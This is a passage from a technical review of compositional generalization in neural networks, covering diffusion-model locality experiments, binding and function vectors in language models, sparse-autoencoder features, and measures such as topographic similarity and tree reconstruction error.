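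Across several designs and stages of training, models with more local dependence could handle more extra objects. In the successful model with the complete grid, this locality was strongest at high noise, when the layout is still forming. At low noise, all the models depended mainly on nearby pixels and little on the requested locations. This fits the earlier suggestion that diffusion models form the layout before the details.

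### Forcing the dependence to be local

Locality and success could be correlated without either causing the other. For example, a design that makes the task easier to learn might produce both. Bradley therefore built a version of the failing models in which dependence has to be local. It divides the image into 16 × 16 cells. To denoise a cell, the network receives only the surrounding patch of 5 × 5 cells, the locations inside that patch, and the patch's position in the image. It denoises the patch and keeps only the middle cell.

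The training images and location information stayed the same, but the limit rose from two to nine for the one-object grid and from three to nine for the list. Even after training on single objects, the local grid model could draw up to five objects, although some merged.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experimenter changed the dependence directly. Working in patches could itself have helped, so Bradley also tested the grid version with patches as large as the whole image. The failure came back, which suggests that locality was the part of the change that mattered.

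The experiment shows that enforcing locality can be enough for success in these scenes, but not that the original model reached seven objects because its dependence was local. Testing that would require making the successful model less local and checking whether it then reaches fewer objects. The scenes also favour this approach because their objects affect each other only through shadows and overlaps, so enforcing locality gives the model nearly the correct rule for combining them.

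The limit of nine is also too high for the list version. When asked for nine objects, it drew nine or more in only 43% of images, below the stated threshold of half. It often put objects in the wrong place, even with three or fewer. The local grid model did better, drawing nine or more objects in 65% of images, but nearly half of those images contained ten. Some training patches without a marked location probably contained an unmarked object, which could explain the extra objects.

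Local dependence in the image cannot explain every success. In another test, Bradley specified the objects' colours but not their positions. A model trained on up to five objects handled up to seven colours, although this test used an easier threshold and only 64 images per test condition. A colour can appear anywhere in the picture, so any separation between colours would have to be in the model's internal features.

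### When scale is enough

The blob and scene experiments suggest that networks often need help to recombine familiar parts. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They built families of tasks from M modules, with up to K modules in each task. A task turns 16 input numbers x into 16 output numbers:

f_z(x) = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

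Θₖ is the table of weights for module k, zₖ is the strength of that module in the task, and Ω is a final layer that all tasks share. An ordinary network receives x and a description of the task and has to produce f_z(x). The experimenters train it on some tasks and test it on others.

The contributions add up before a cut-off, as in the hand-worked boundary example. The separate outputs therefore don't determine the joint output, even though the rule is simple and fixed. Redhardt and colleagues also require that a reasonably short program can generate all the tasks, which excludes a lookup table with an unrelated entry for every combination.

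In experiments that withheld up to 99% of the tasks from training, performance on the withheld tasks improved as the number of possible tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for good performance grew more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better on withheld tasks, although they can memorise more of the training tasks.

The form of the task description mattered little. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained at least 95% of the variance on new tasks for all six kinds of description, including a list of module strengths, a sentence, a scrambled code, and a set of example inputs and outputs. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than the simpler networks. Redhardt and colleagues found similar patterns in a second family of tasks, where the network chose actions in a small grid world according to a combination of preferences.

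To succeed on new combinations, the network had to see every module during training, and the training tasks could not split the modules into two groups that never mixed. The proof for additive decoders requires the same kind of link between combinations. Performance dropped when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were especially common.

### Why a compact solution exists

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network does not need a separate solution for each combination. In their construction, the first layer adds up the weights of the active modules. The network then has to multiply these sums by the inputs, which is not a basic operation in a ReLU network. It can do this with squares, because

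ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4

ReLU units can approximate the squaring function with connected line segments. Shorter segments make the approximation more accurate but require more units. The remaining layers add up the products, apply the cut-off and compute the output. For an error of at most ε, the whole network needs no more than a constant times M/ε² neurons.

This bound grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows much faster. Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32, for example, doubles the bound but increases the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960.

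The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. The experiments suggest that training often finds something close to it for these tasks. A later version of the paper is more cautiously titled *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*.

### Reconciling the results

The blob networks failed even though their training data met both coverage conditions. Every coordinate value appeared, and shared values linked all the training positions. The shape of the gap in the training data doesn't obviously explain the failure either. In one test, Redhardt and colleagues trained networks only on tasks that included at least one of a few common modules. This left out a block of combinations, much like the missing corner in the blob experiment, but the networks still generalised.

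How the parts combine may matter more. The modules add up before a cut-off, which suits an ordinary network, while the coordinates of a blob have to multiply. But the experiments also differ in network size and the number of factors. Training much larger networks on blobs, with the same region withheld, would help show whether scale can overcome the problem.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and diversity of training data separately for models that recognise images. More diverse data improved performance on new combinations, but more data alone did not. The digit experiments of 2018 support the same conclusion. Uselis and colleagues also show that if a model's features for different concepts add up linearly, two combinations for each concept value are enough for perfect generalisation, so the variety a model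 needs depends on how it already represents the concepts.

### Reading the modules from the activations

Redhardt and colleagues tested whether the networks represent the modules internally. They trained a linear decoder, which predicts each module's strength as a weighted sum of hidden activations, and tested it on tasks that neither the network nor the decoder had seen. The decoder recovered the modules more accurately from networks that did better on new tasks. Across network sizes, decoding accuracy accounted for 84% to 93% of the variation in performance, depending on the kind of task description.

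When the description lists the module strengths, a linear decoder can read them perfectly from the input, but not from the deeper layers of networks that failed on new tasks. The blob networks lost the separation of x and y in a similar way.

A second theorem partly explains this. If two different tasks had the same description, a network would give the same answers for both and would have to be wrong on at least one. So if a network is right on almost all tasks, the modules must be recoverable from the description. Experiments, rather than the theorem, show that a linear decoder can find the modules in the hidden activations.

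### What the measurements inside SDXL found

Large image generators learn from captioned photographs with no list of factors, so researchers can't control the combinations as precisely. Bradley instead looked for the same kind of local dependence in SDXL, an open text-to-image model from 2023. The prompt asked for a photograph of a dog, a horse and a cat, in that order from left to right. Bradley replaced one word at a time with an empty token and measured how the model's estimate changed at different places in the image.

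Each word had almost the same influence at different places in the image. If the model had treated the regions separately, "dog" would have mattered mostly on the left and "cat" mostly on the right. SDXL also rarely put all three animals where the prompt asked for them. Each pixel depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise, so the model mainly failed to tie words to clear regions.

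Bradley then compared how 24 short prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories changed the network's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.41 to 0.47 for pairs of prompts in the same category and 0.27 to 0.33 for pairs in different categories, depending on the part of the network.

This is weak evidence that SDXL keeps different kinds of concept apart. The theory requires a similarity of zero, or an angle of 90 degrees, between concepts that control separate features, but a similarity of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was between 1.4 and 1.6 inside the network, but it was already 1.42 in the pixels. So part of the pattern may only reflect that pictures of two animals look more alike than a picture of an animal and a picture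 of food.

### Objects and attributes in text-to-image models

Redhardt and colleagues linked their decoding measure to failures in four text-to-image models: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 Medium, and FLUX.1-dev. They wrote 27 families of prompts, each with slots for different words. One family describes an animal wearing a piece of clothing, with food for eyes, such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. Others specify an exact number of objects, or three animals made of fire, ice and wood.

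A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the parts in each image, and an image counted as a success only if every answer matched the prompt. The researchers also trained linear classifiers to recover the parts from the generator's activations, and tested them on combinations that were not in the classifiers' training data. They used activations from layers late in the network or at its narrowest point, because earlier layers receive the text so directly that decoding would be trivial.

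Families whose parts were easier to decode also had higher success rates. Decodability accounted for 49% of the variation in success rates between families in FLUX.1-dev, 50% in SDXL, 66% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 76% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Roughly the same families were difficult for all four models.

The direction of cause and effect is less clear. The classifiers used activations from several points during generation, including the final step, when the image is nearly complete. If the model has left out the Hawaiian shirt, there may be no shirt for a classifier to detect. Decodability could partly measure whether the image is correct, without explaining why. A better test would use activations only from early steps, then change the decoded directions to see whether the image improves.

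These four models appeared in 2023 and 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to newer image generators. The method would work on any current model with accessible activations.

### When nobody knows what is new

A success with an unusual prompt is hard to interpret without the training data. A picture of a cat eating sushi may not be a new combination for SDXL, because its training set is not public and could contain many such pictures. To check a case like this, Bradley used a 2023 model trained on a known set of 50 million Flickr images. A search of the captions found a cat eating sushi, in a description of a mural on a restaurant wall. It found no cow jumping over a candlestick, but the model could still produce some plausible images of one.

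This suggests that large models can generate combinations that were absent from their training data. However, the evidence is only a few examples, and a search of captions is not conclusive because a caption may omit something in the picture. The similarity between concepts inside this model followed much the same pattern as in SDXL, with ratios of 1.49 to 1.68.

Failures are also ambiguous. If a model cannot draw a bicycle made of soap bubbles, it may be unable to combine two familiar parts, or its training data may have included too few soap bubbles for it to learn what they look like. Redhardt and colleagues' results with rare modules suggest the second explanation is a serious possibility. When the training data are closed, outside researchers cannot tell these cases apart or check whether the data cover the parts well enough for scale to help. Developers could distinguish the two cases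 by removing selected combinations from the training set, keeping many examples of each part, and then prompting the trained model for the missing combinations.

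## Moving and adding internal vectors in language models

Language models also learn from text that outsiders usually cannot inspect, but an experimenter can write a short text that pairs names and facts at random, so that the model cannot have memorised the pairs. Suppose one text places Alice in France and another places Carol in Italy and Dan in Egypt. The experimenter runs the model on the first text and saves its activation vectors at "France", then runs it on the second text and replaces the vectors at "Italy" with the saved ones. If the vectors act as a reusable part, the model should now answer that Carol lives in Paris and still answer that Dan lives in Cairo. If every answer only became less certain, the vectors would affect the model's answers without acting as a reusable part.

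### Parts tied to roles

Smolensky's tensor product representation, his more exact alternative to coffee vectors that vary with the container, adds up one product for each part:

T = Σₖ fₖ rₖᵀ

Here fₖ is the vector for the k-th part and rₖ the vector for its role. Each product is a grid with one entry for every pairing of a number from fₖ with a number from rₖ. For "dog bites man", let dog be (1, 2), man (3, 1), the biter role (1, 1) and the bitten role (1, −1).

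| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog as biter | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| man as bitten | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

To find the biter, we multiply each row of the sum by (1, 1) and add, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), the dog. The result is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. To replace the dog with a cat, (0, 3), we subtract the dog's grid and add the cat's, which gives the rows (3, −3) and (4, 2). Reading out the bitten party still gives (3, 1), the man.

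Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, looked for this structure in a network that nobody had designed to have it. The network reads a command such as "jump opposite left", compresses it into a single vector of 100 numbers, and decodes that vector into a list of actions. The researchers trained a second network to assign each word one of up to 50 roles, so that the tensor product formula, followed by a linear map, best approximated the real vectors. Given these approximations, the decoder produced the complete correct list for 94.83% of commands. It did so for 6.68% when the roles counted positions from the left, and for 44% with the best scheme designed by hand.

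They then performed what they call constituent surgery. In the encoding of "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", they subtracted the vector for "run" in its role and added the vector for "look" in the same role. The decoder's output then had a look in place of every run, and the jumps and turns were unchanged. Four more replacements in the same encoding also worked, and accuracy remained high across long series of replacements.

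However, a word's role can depend on other words. For example, the last word of a subcommand gets a different role depending on whether the subcommand precedes or follows "after". When a replacement changed the roles of other words, Soulos and colleagues updated those words' vectors too. They also never replaced "and" or "after", which affect many roles. But they were able to write down the rules for assigning roles, and these rules exactly predicted the roles in 98.7% of test commands. One can therefore calculate in advance how a word's contribution varies with context.

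The commands come from an artificial language whose rules have no exceptions. Soulos and colleagues also analysed four networks that encode ordinary English sentences, and found no good evidence of the same structure. For three of the four, giving every word the same role approximated the encodings about as well as giving words different roles.

### Marks that link a person to a country

A transformer does not have to compress a whole sentence into one vector, but it still has to record which country belongs to which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it adds a matching mark to both:

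vector at the k-th person = f_E(person) + b_E(k)

vector at the k-th country = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

The binding vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) depend on the number k but not on the person or country. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding vector has the same number as Bob's.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, with texts about two people. They replaced the vectors at one country with those from another text and kept the vectors at the remaining words fixed, so the replacement could affect only the processing of the question. The model then gave the new country's capital for the person linked to the original country, and its answer about the other person did not change. When they replaced both a person and that person's country, the model answered correctly about the new person and did not clearly favor any answer about the old one.

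The link could still depend on where the words appear in the text. The model encodes position separately, so Feng and Steinhardt could make the model treat a vector as if it were elsewhere in the text. Swapping the positions of the two people or the two countries hardly changed the answers. Countries in later positions became slightly more likely for both people, which suggests a general bias rather than a change in the links.

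The most specific test exchanges only the marks. Nobody can observe a mark on its own, but the content cancels if one subtracts the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second:

Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Adding Δ_A to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their marks. Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ_A from 500 samples. The table shows how often the model then chose the country that the original text gives.

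| Marks exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00. The score covers only the countries in the text and corrects for a general preference for some of them, so it does not measure whether the model would write a sensible full answer.

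These results show how units can add inside a network without having additive effects. If the effects on accuracy were additive, exchanging both sets of marks would give an accuracy of 0.00 + 0.00 − 0.99 = −0.99 for the first person, which is impossible. The actual accuracy is 0.97. The correct rule, which is to compare the marks, predicts all four rows.

The marks also transfer between tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between marks and added differences measured elsewhere. Differences from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, and those from a version that lists all the people before all the countries gave 0.87. Those from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, but those from short biographies gave only 0.47, not far above the 0.33 expected by chance. They also report a question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism,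 so the account does not cover every kind of link.

### Retrieval by position, by name or by pointer

Later studies suggest that the marks mostly record order. In this view, which *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) summarises, the model gives each group of linked words an order number and later uses that number to retrieve the answer. This is compatible with the position test, because a vector can still encode "first pair" after an experimenter moves it.

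Most of the early evidence came from texts with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 and designed pairs of texts in which each possible mechanism predicts a different answer.

| Pair | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

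The first text ends with a question about what Tim loves, and the second with a question about what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieves its answer, the experimenters copy the vector at the last token of the second text into the first. If that vector carries the position of Ann's pair, the answer should be jam, the second item in the first text. If it carries Ann's name, the answer should be ale. If it carries a direct pointer to the second text's answer, pie, the model should locate pie and return it.

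Position accounted for nearly all the answers when it indicated the beginning or end of a list of 20, but only about 20% when it indicated the middle. There, many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs, and names and pointers had more influence. Pointers matter most when the question names the food and asks for the person. A transformer's attention does not reach later words, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes after it. To check that the pointer is not simply the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", was missing from the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later.

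They then wrote down a rule for all three signals. The score of the i-th pair is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · 1[i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the pairs indicated by position, name and pointer. N is a bell curve around i_P that is wider in the middle of the list, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 20 pairs there are 8,000 combinations of the three signals. They fitted the weights on 70% of these and tested the rule on combinations they had set aside. In the model Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule that always chose the pair indicated by position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every pair the same probability.

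This is stronger evidence of predictable composition than a set of successful swaps, because the experimenters fixed a rule and checked it on new combinations. But the rule predicts averages over 150 interventions, and individual texts may vary more. The rule also leaves out an effect Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, in which signals for nearby pairs strengthen or weaken each other.

How much a model relies on each mechanism also depends on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text mainly used position, while related models also trained on images mainly matched content. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for separate sets of directions within attention that encode order and names, which could eventually let experimenters swap one without the other.

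A person can also have several properties, such as a birthplace and a current home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that the vectors at such properties form a rough grid in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, with one direction for the person's index and another for the relation's index. Moving a vector along the relation direction made the answer for the next relation more likely and the original answer less likely. Disturbing vectors within this grid lowered accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

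However, a grid measured in texts about one subject did not reliably fit texts about another. The fit improved after Dai and colleagues shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two subjects. This is weak evidence that the grid transfers, because they computed a separate shift for each cell, and anyone applying the shifts has to know the right cell already.

Many of these experiments estimate a mark by subtracting one average from another. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that this method assumes marks combine with content roughly by addition. If a model stores some links in another way, the experiments may miss part of the mechanism.

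### Training data that produce movable parts

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when such marks develop. In one task, the network reads two pairs of arbitrary tokens, each a name and a property, then reads one of the names again and has to produce its property. When any token could be either a name or a property, exchanging the marks switched the answer in 100% of cases. When each token was always a name or always a property in training, the rate was 44%. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it was 23%.

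In another task, a network receives one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and has to complete a new sequence with the same pattern. Li and Webb averaged the vectors at the example's third token for each pattern, then subtracted one average and added the other. This switched the answer to the other pattern in 98% of cases if tokens could appear as both A and B during training, but almost never if each token always had the same role. Both kinds of network solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly, so one could not tell from their answers alone which kind had an exchangeable part.

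The low figure may exaggerate the difference, because Li and Webb measured it on unfamiliar sequences that reversed the tokens' usual roles. Names and countries also have fairly fixed roles in ordinary English, yet LLaMA developed exchangeable marks, so other kinds of variety may be enough. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, for example, raising the number of patterns from two to ten increased the rate from 5% to 95%. Simpler networks without attention reached 100% in both tasks, so attention was unnecessary.

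### Adding vectors for tasks

A vector can also represent a task. If a prompt contains several examples of a task, certain attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) help the model identify the task. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector. If an experimenter adds this vector to the last token of a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task.

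Todd and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), tested whether these vectors combine. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one vector makes the model copy the first item, another makes it name the first item's capital, and a third makes it copy the last item. If the tasks consist of separate parts for "first or last" and "copy or capital", then

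v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

and adding the result should produce "Paris". This is the rectangle rule for additive decoders, applied to vectors instead of images.

The summed vector worked for some tasks in GPT-J, a 2021 language model, and in a few cases it worked better than giving the model ten examples. It did not work for others, including some for which a function vector taken directly from examples of the combined task worked well. In those cases the model can use a vector for the combined task, so the sum must either lack something specific to the combination or contain something that interferes.

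The effect of a copied vector also depends on which token it comes from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only when they come from the colon just before an answer. Vectors from other tokens in the same examples had much less effect, so knowing the task is not enough to predict what a copied vector will do.

### Features that add up but do not stay separate

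Instead of choosing a task in advance, researchers can use the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, which they call features. The autoencoder's usual training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction from the features, and fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i. The second term pushes most strengths to zero. If a feature represents one concept, one might expect that strengthening it changes only that concept.

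In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial English sentences that vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They left the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, unchanged, but varied how often two concepts occurred together in the sentences used to train the autoencoders. For example, science sentences could have positive sentiment more often than chance. For each concept, they chose the feature with the largest estimated influence and set it to five times its highest normal value. They then used linear classifiers on the model's final layer to measure the change in each concept.

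They call features independent if strengthening one doesn't affect other concepts, and disjoint if the effect of strengthening two together equals the sum of their separate effects. Suppose strengthening a sentiment feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2, and strengthening a science feature raises them by 0.8. The features are not independent, because the science feature changes sentiment. But they are disjoint if strengthening both raises the log-odds by 2.8.

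Mueller and colleagues measured independence by dividing the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept by the total effect of other concepts' features on it. Selectivity, a related measure, is a feature's effect on its own concept divided by its total effect on the other concepts. The table shows averages for Pythia-70M and how well the sum of separate effects predicted the joint effect on positive sentiment.

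| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Independence | Selectivity | R² of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The ReLU version uses the objective above, Top-K keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and the sparse shift version learns from differences between sentences. The results in Gemma were similar, and the lowest R² was 0.93. Strong correlations in training did not make the features less independent, although most methods recognised the concepts less accurately once the correlation exceeded 0.5.

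A selectivity of 0.3 means that the unwanted effects add up to about 3.3 times the intended one. With eight unwanted effects, each would average about 40% of the intended effect, so the features still favour their own concept. But anyone using the science feature to change the subject would probably change the sentiment as well. These side effects are compatible with predictable composition if one has measured them, because the joint result then follows from a fixed rule. They are a problem for someone who knows only the feature's label.

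The nearly perfect sums may be partly due to how Mueller and colleagues measured them. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so part of any added vector reaches the final layer directly. A linear classifier there adds two such contributions together, whatever the features represent. The sparse shift autoencoders were trained on the final layer, and if the steering also took place there, exact addition was unavoidable. Checking whether the sums also predict the text the model writes would be a harder test.

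### When one feature stands for a combination

The training objective can also lead an autoencoder to learn a separate feature for a frequent combination. Suppose "positive" and "science" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a sentence contains both. Two separate features, each with a strength of 1, reconstruct the activation exactly with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions does so with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Because an autoencoder has a limited number of features, a combined feature is useful mainly for common combinations. In the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, most features still corresponded to a single concept.

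Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, suggest that combined features could also come from the model itself. If it binds concepts by something like a tensor product, 1,000 basic features could produce a million pairs, each with its own direction. They cite a published catalogue that has one feature for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. A rare combination, such as "inspiring architecture", might never get a feature because the autoencoder's training data contains too few examples.

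The two explanations predict different things about a combined feature. If the autoencoder learned the feature only because it lowered the penalty, the combined direction should be close to a weighted sum of the directions for its parts. If the model has a specific vector for the combination, the sum should not fully match the combined direction, and adding the parts separately should have a different effect from adding the combined feature.

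### Who bit whom

Autoencoders of this kind assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores information as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas object that a plain sum cannot record relations. With the vectors from the tensor product example, dog plus man and man plus dog both equal (4, 3), so we cannot tell from the sum who bit whom. Their own example is a duck perched on a capybara, which would have the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck.

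A defender of linear features can reply with a construction that Wattenberg and Viégas themselves describe. Instead of x + y, the network stores

r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices for the two roles. This is still a sum of feature vectors, but "dog as biter" now has a different vector from "dog as bitten". The tensor product is a special case. In the earlier example, A turns any noun (a, b) into (a, a, b, b), and B turns it into (a, −a, b, −b). "Dog bites man" becomes (4, −2, 3, 1), the same four numbers as in the grid, while "man bites dog" becomes (4, 2, 3, −1). A transformer has a further advantage, because it can keep the dog and the man at separate tokens and add a mark to each. Feng and Steinhardt's exchanges show that addition of this kind can record who belongs with what. The speech networks that store neighbouring sounds in perpendicular directions also fit the formula.

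The reply creates a problem for anyone who works with a list of features. An autoencoder would find separate features for the dog as biter and the dog as bitten, and the list would not show that both concern the same animal. Removing one feature might leave the other in place. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this could explain why the best direction for detecting a property such as toxic language is sometimes a poor direction for controlling it.

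The network composes predictably if the same matrices A and B apply to every noun. A researcher could then estimate them from the vectors for "dog" and "man" and use them to predict the vectors for "duck" and "capybara" in both roles. If each noun instead had two unrelated vectors, the representation would still be linear, but knowing how the network represents "dog bites man" would not help to predict how it represents "man bites dog". Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single transformation that pairs up many duplicate features, meaning features for the same noun in different roles. Finding one would be strong evidence for a shared rule.

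## How compositionality is measured

If a network represents every sentence as Ax + By, one can search for the matrices A and B and the noun vectors x and y that best fit its activations, then measure the remaining error. Tree reconstruction error, one of several measures that score a whole set of representations, works roughly this way. The average causal effect and the interaction residual describe only particular units or pairs. Average information gain and mode connectivity describe how a decoder responds to its tokens, and linear decodability shows only that one can read the parts from the activations.

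Much of the work on measuring compositionality comes from the study of emergent communication, in which two networks develop their own code. The sender takes an object as input and produces a short string of symbols, and the receiver has to identify the object from the string. The sender is like the encoder of a tokenizer with a codebook, and the receiver is like the decoder, so measures of their messages also apply to tokens.

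### Two codes for nine objects

Suppose the objects are circles, squares and triangles in red, blue and green, with the colours numbered c = 0, 1, 2 and the shapes numbered s = 0, 1, 2. A plain code sends c followed by s. A mixed code sends c − s followed by c + s, keeping only the remainder after division by 3, so that −1 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 1. Each cell shows the plain message, then the mixed one.

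| | Circle (0) | Square (1) | Triangle (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0) | 00, 00 | 01, 21 | 02, 12 |
| Blue (1) | 10, 11 | 11, 02 | 12, 20 |
| Green (2) | 20, 22 | 21, 10 | 22, 01 |

The mixed code depends on context. Replacing a circle with a square changes the message from 00 to 21 if the object is red, but from 11 to 02 if it is blue. Yet a fixed rule decodes every message. The colour is given by the remainder when twice the sum of the digits is divided by 3, and the shape by the remainder when twice the second digit minus the first is divided by 3, with the subtraction done before the doubling. For the message 20, twice the sum is 4, which leaves 1, so the object is blue. Twice the difference is −4, which leaves 2, so it is a triangle.

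### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity tests whether similar inputs have similar codes:

topsim = ρ(d_in(xᵢ, xⱼ), d_code(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)))

Here f(x) is the code for input x, and ρ is the rank correlation between the two distances over all pairs of inputs. For the nine objects, d_in can be the number of attributes that differ and d_code the number of digits that differ.

Of the 36 pairs of objects, half differ in one attribute and half in both. In the plain code the two distances are always equal, so the score is 1. In the mixed code, pairs that differ in one attribute differ in both digits, and pairs that differ in both attributes differ in only one digit, so the score is −1, the lowest possible. Assigning the nine messages at random would give a score of 0 on average.

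Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added a stricter measure, positional disentanglement, which tests whether each position in the message is about a single attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

L is the length of the message, and I(sⱼ; a) is the information that the symbol at position j gives about attribute a. The attributes a₁ and a₂ are the two it gives the most information about, and H(sⱼ) is the symbol's entropy, a measure of how much it varies. The plain code scores 1, and the mixed code scores 0 because a single digit gives no information about colour or shape.

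### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed rebuilding each representation from vectors for its parts. The researcher chooses a distance δ and a composition rule ∗, and then finds the vectors η that minimise

TRE = (1/n) Σᵢ δ(f(xᵢ), η_colour(i) ∗ η_shape(i))

Inputs with more levels of structure form a tree, and the rule applies at each branch. Zero means a perfect reconstruction.

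For the nine objects, three numbers represent each digit of a message, with a 1 for the digit that occurs and 0 for the others. Let ∗ be ordinary addition and δ the squared distance. In the plain code, red is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and square is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Their sum represents the message 01, so the error is zero, as it is for the other objects. In the mixed code, every colour occurs once with each digit in each position, and so does every shape. The best sum therefore predicts ⅓ for every digit regardless of the object, which gives an error of 2 × [(⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)²] = 4/3.

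The operation ∗ can also add the messages digit by digit, keeping the remainder when each sum is divided by 3. If red is 00, blue 11, green 22, circle 00, square 21 and triangle 12, this rule gives the correct message for all nine combinations. A blue triangle, for example, is 11 + 12 = 23, which becomes 20.

| Measure | Plain code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −1 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
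| Reconstruction error, ordinary addition | 0 | 1.33 |
| Reconstruction error, addition with remainders | 0 | 0 |

The score therefore depends on which rules the researcher allows. Andreas shows that if ∗ can be any function, some choice always gives an error of zero, provided each input has its own description. A safer version would fit the vectors on some objects and use them to predict the messages for the rest. Under the remainder rule, the messages for the three red objects and the three circles determine the other four. For the blue square, 11 + 21 − 00 = 32, which becomes 02, the correct message. Andreas's definition does not require such predictions, because it fits and scores the vectors on the same inputs.

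*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) compared seven measures on hand-made codes for 25 colours and 25 shapes. Six of the codes followed a rule more complicated than the plain one. They included a mixed code and a code that leaves out the colour or shape when the context makes it unnecessary. Only tree reconstruction error, with the rule Aη + Bη′, gave all six good scores. This version of the error scores every possible symbol instead of using squared distance, so addition can reproduce many mixed codes, but not one that wraps around as completely as the nine-object code. When the rule was a small neural network, the error was low even for random messages.

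The measure also works on activation vectors. Andreas applied it to vectors for two-word phrases and found that the error tended to be lower for phrases people rated as more compositional, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Research project" had a low error, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had high ones. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) does the same for phrases inside language models, using grammar to divide them into parts.

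### Short programs over parts

Both measures require the researcher to know the parts. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, instead define the parts as whatever gives the shortest description. Let Z be a large set of activation vectors and K(Z) the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They assume that this program first lists a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector, then applies a function f that turns sentences into vectors, and finally corrects the remaining errors. With W for the sentences and p for the probabilities that allow the program to store them compactly, the definition is

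C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = [K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

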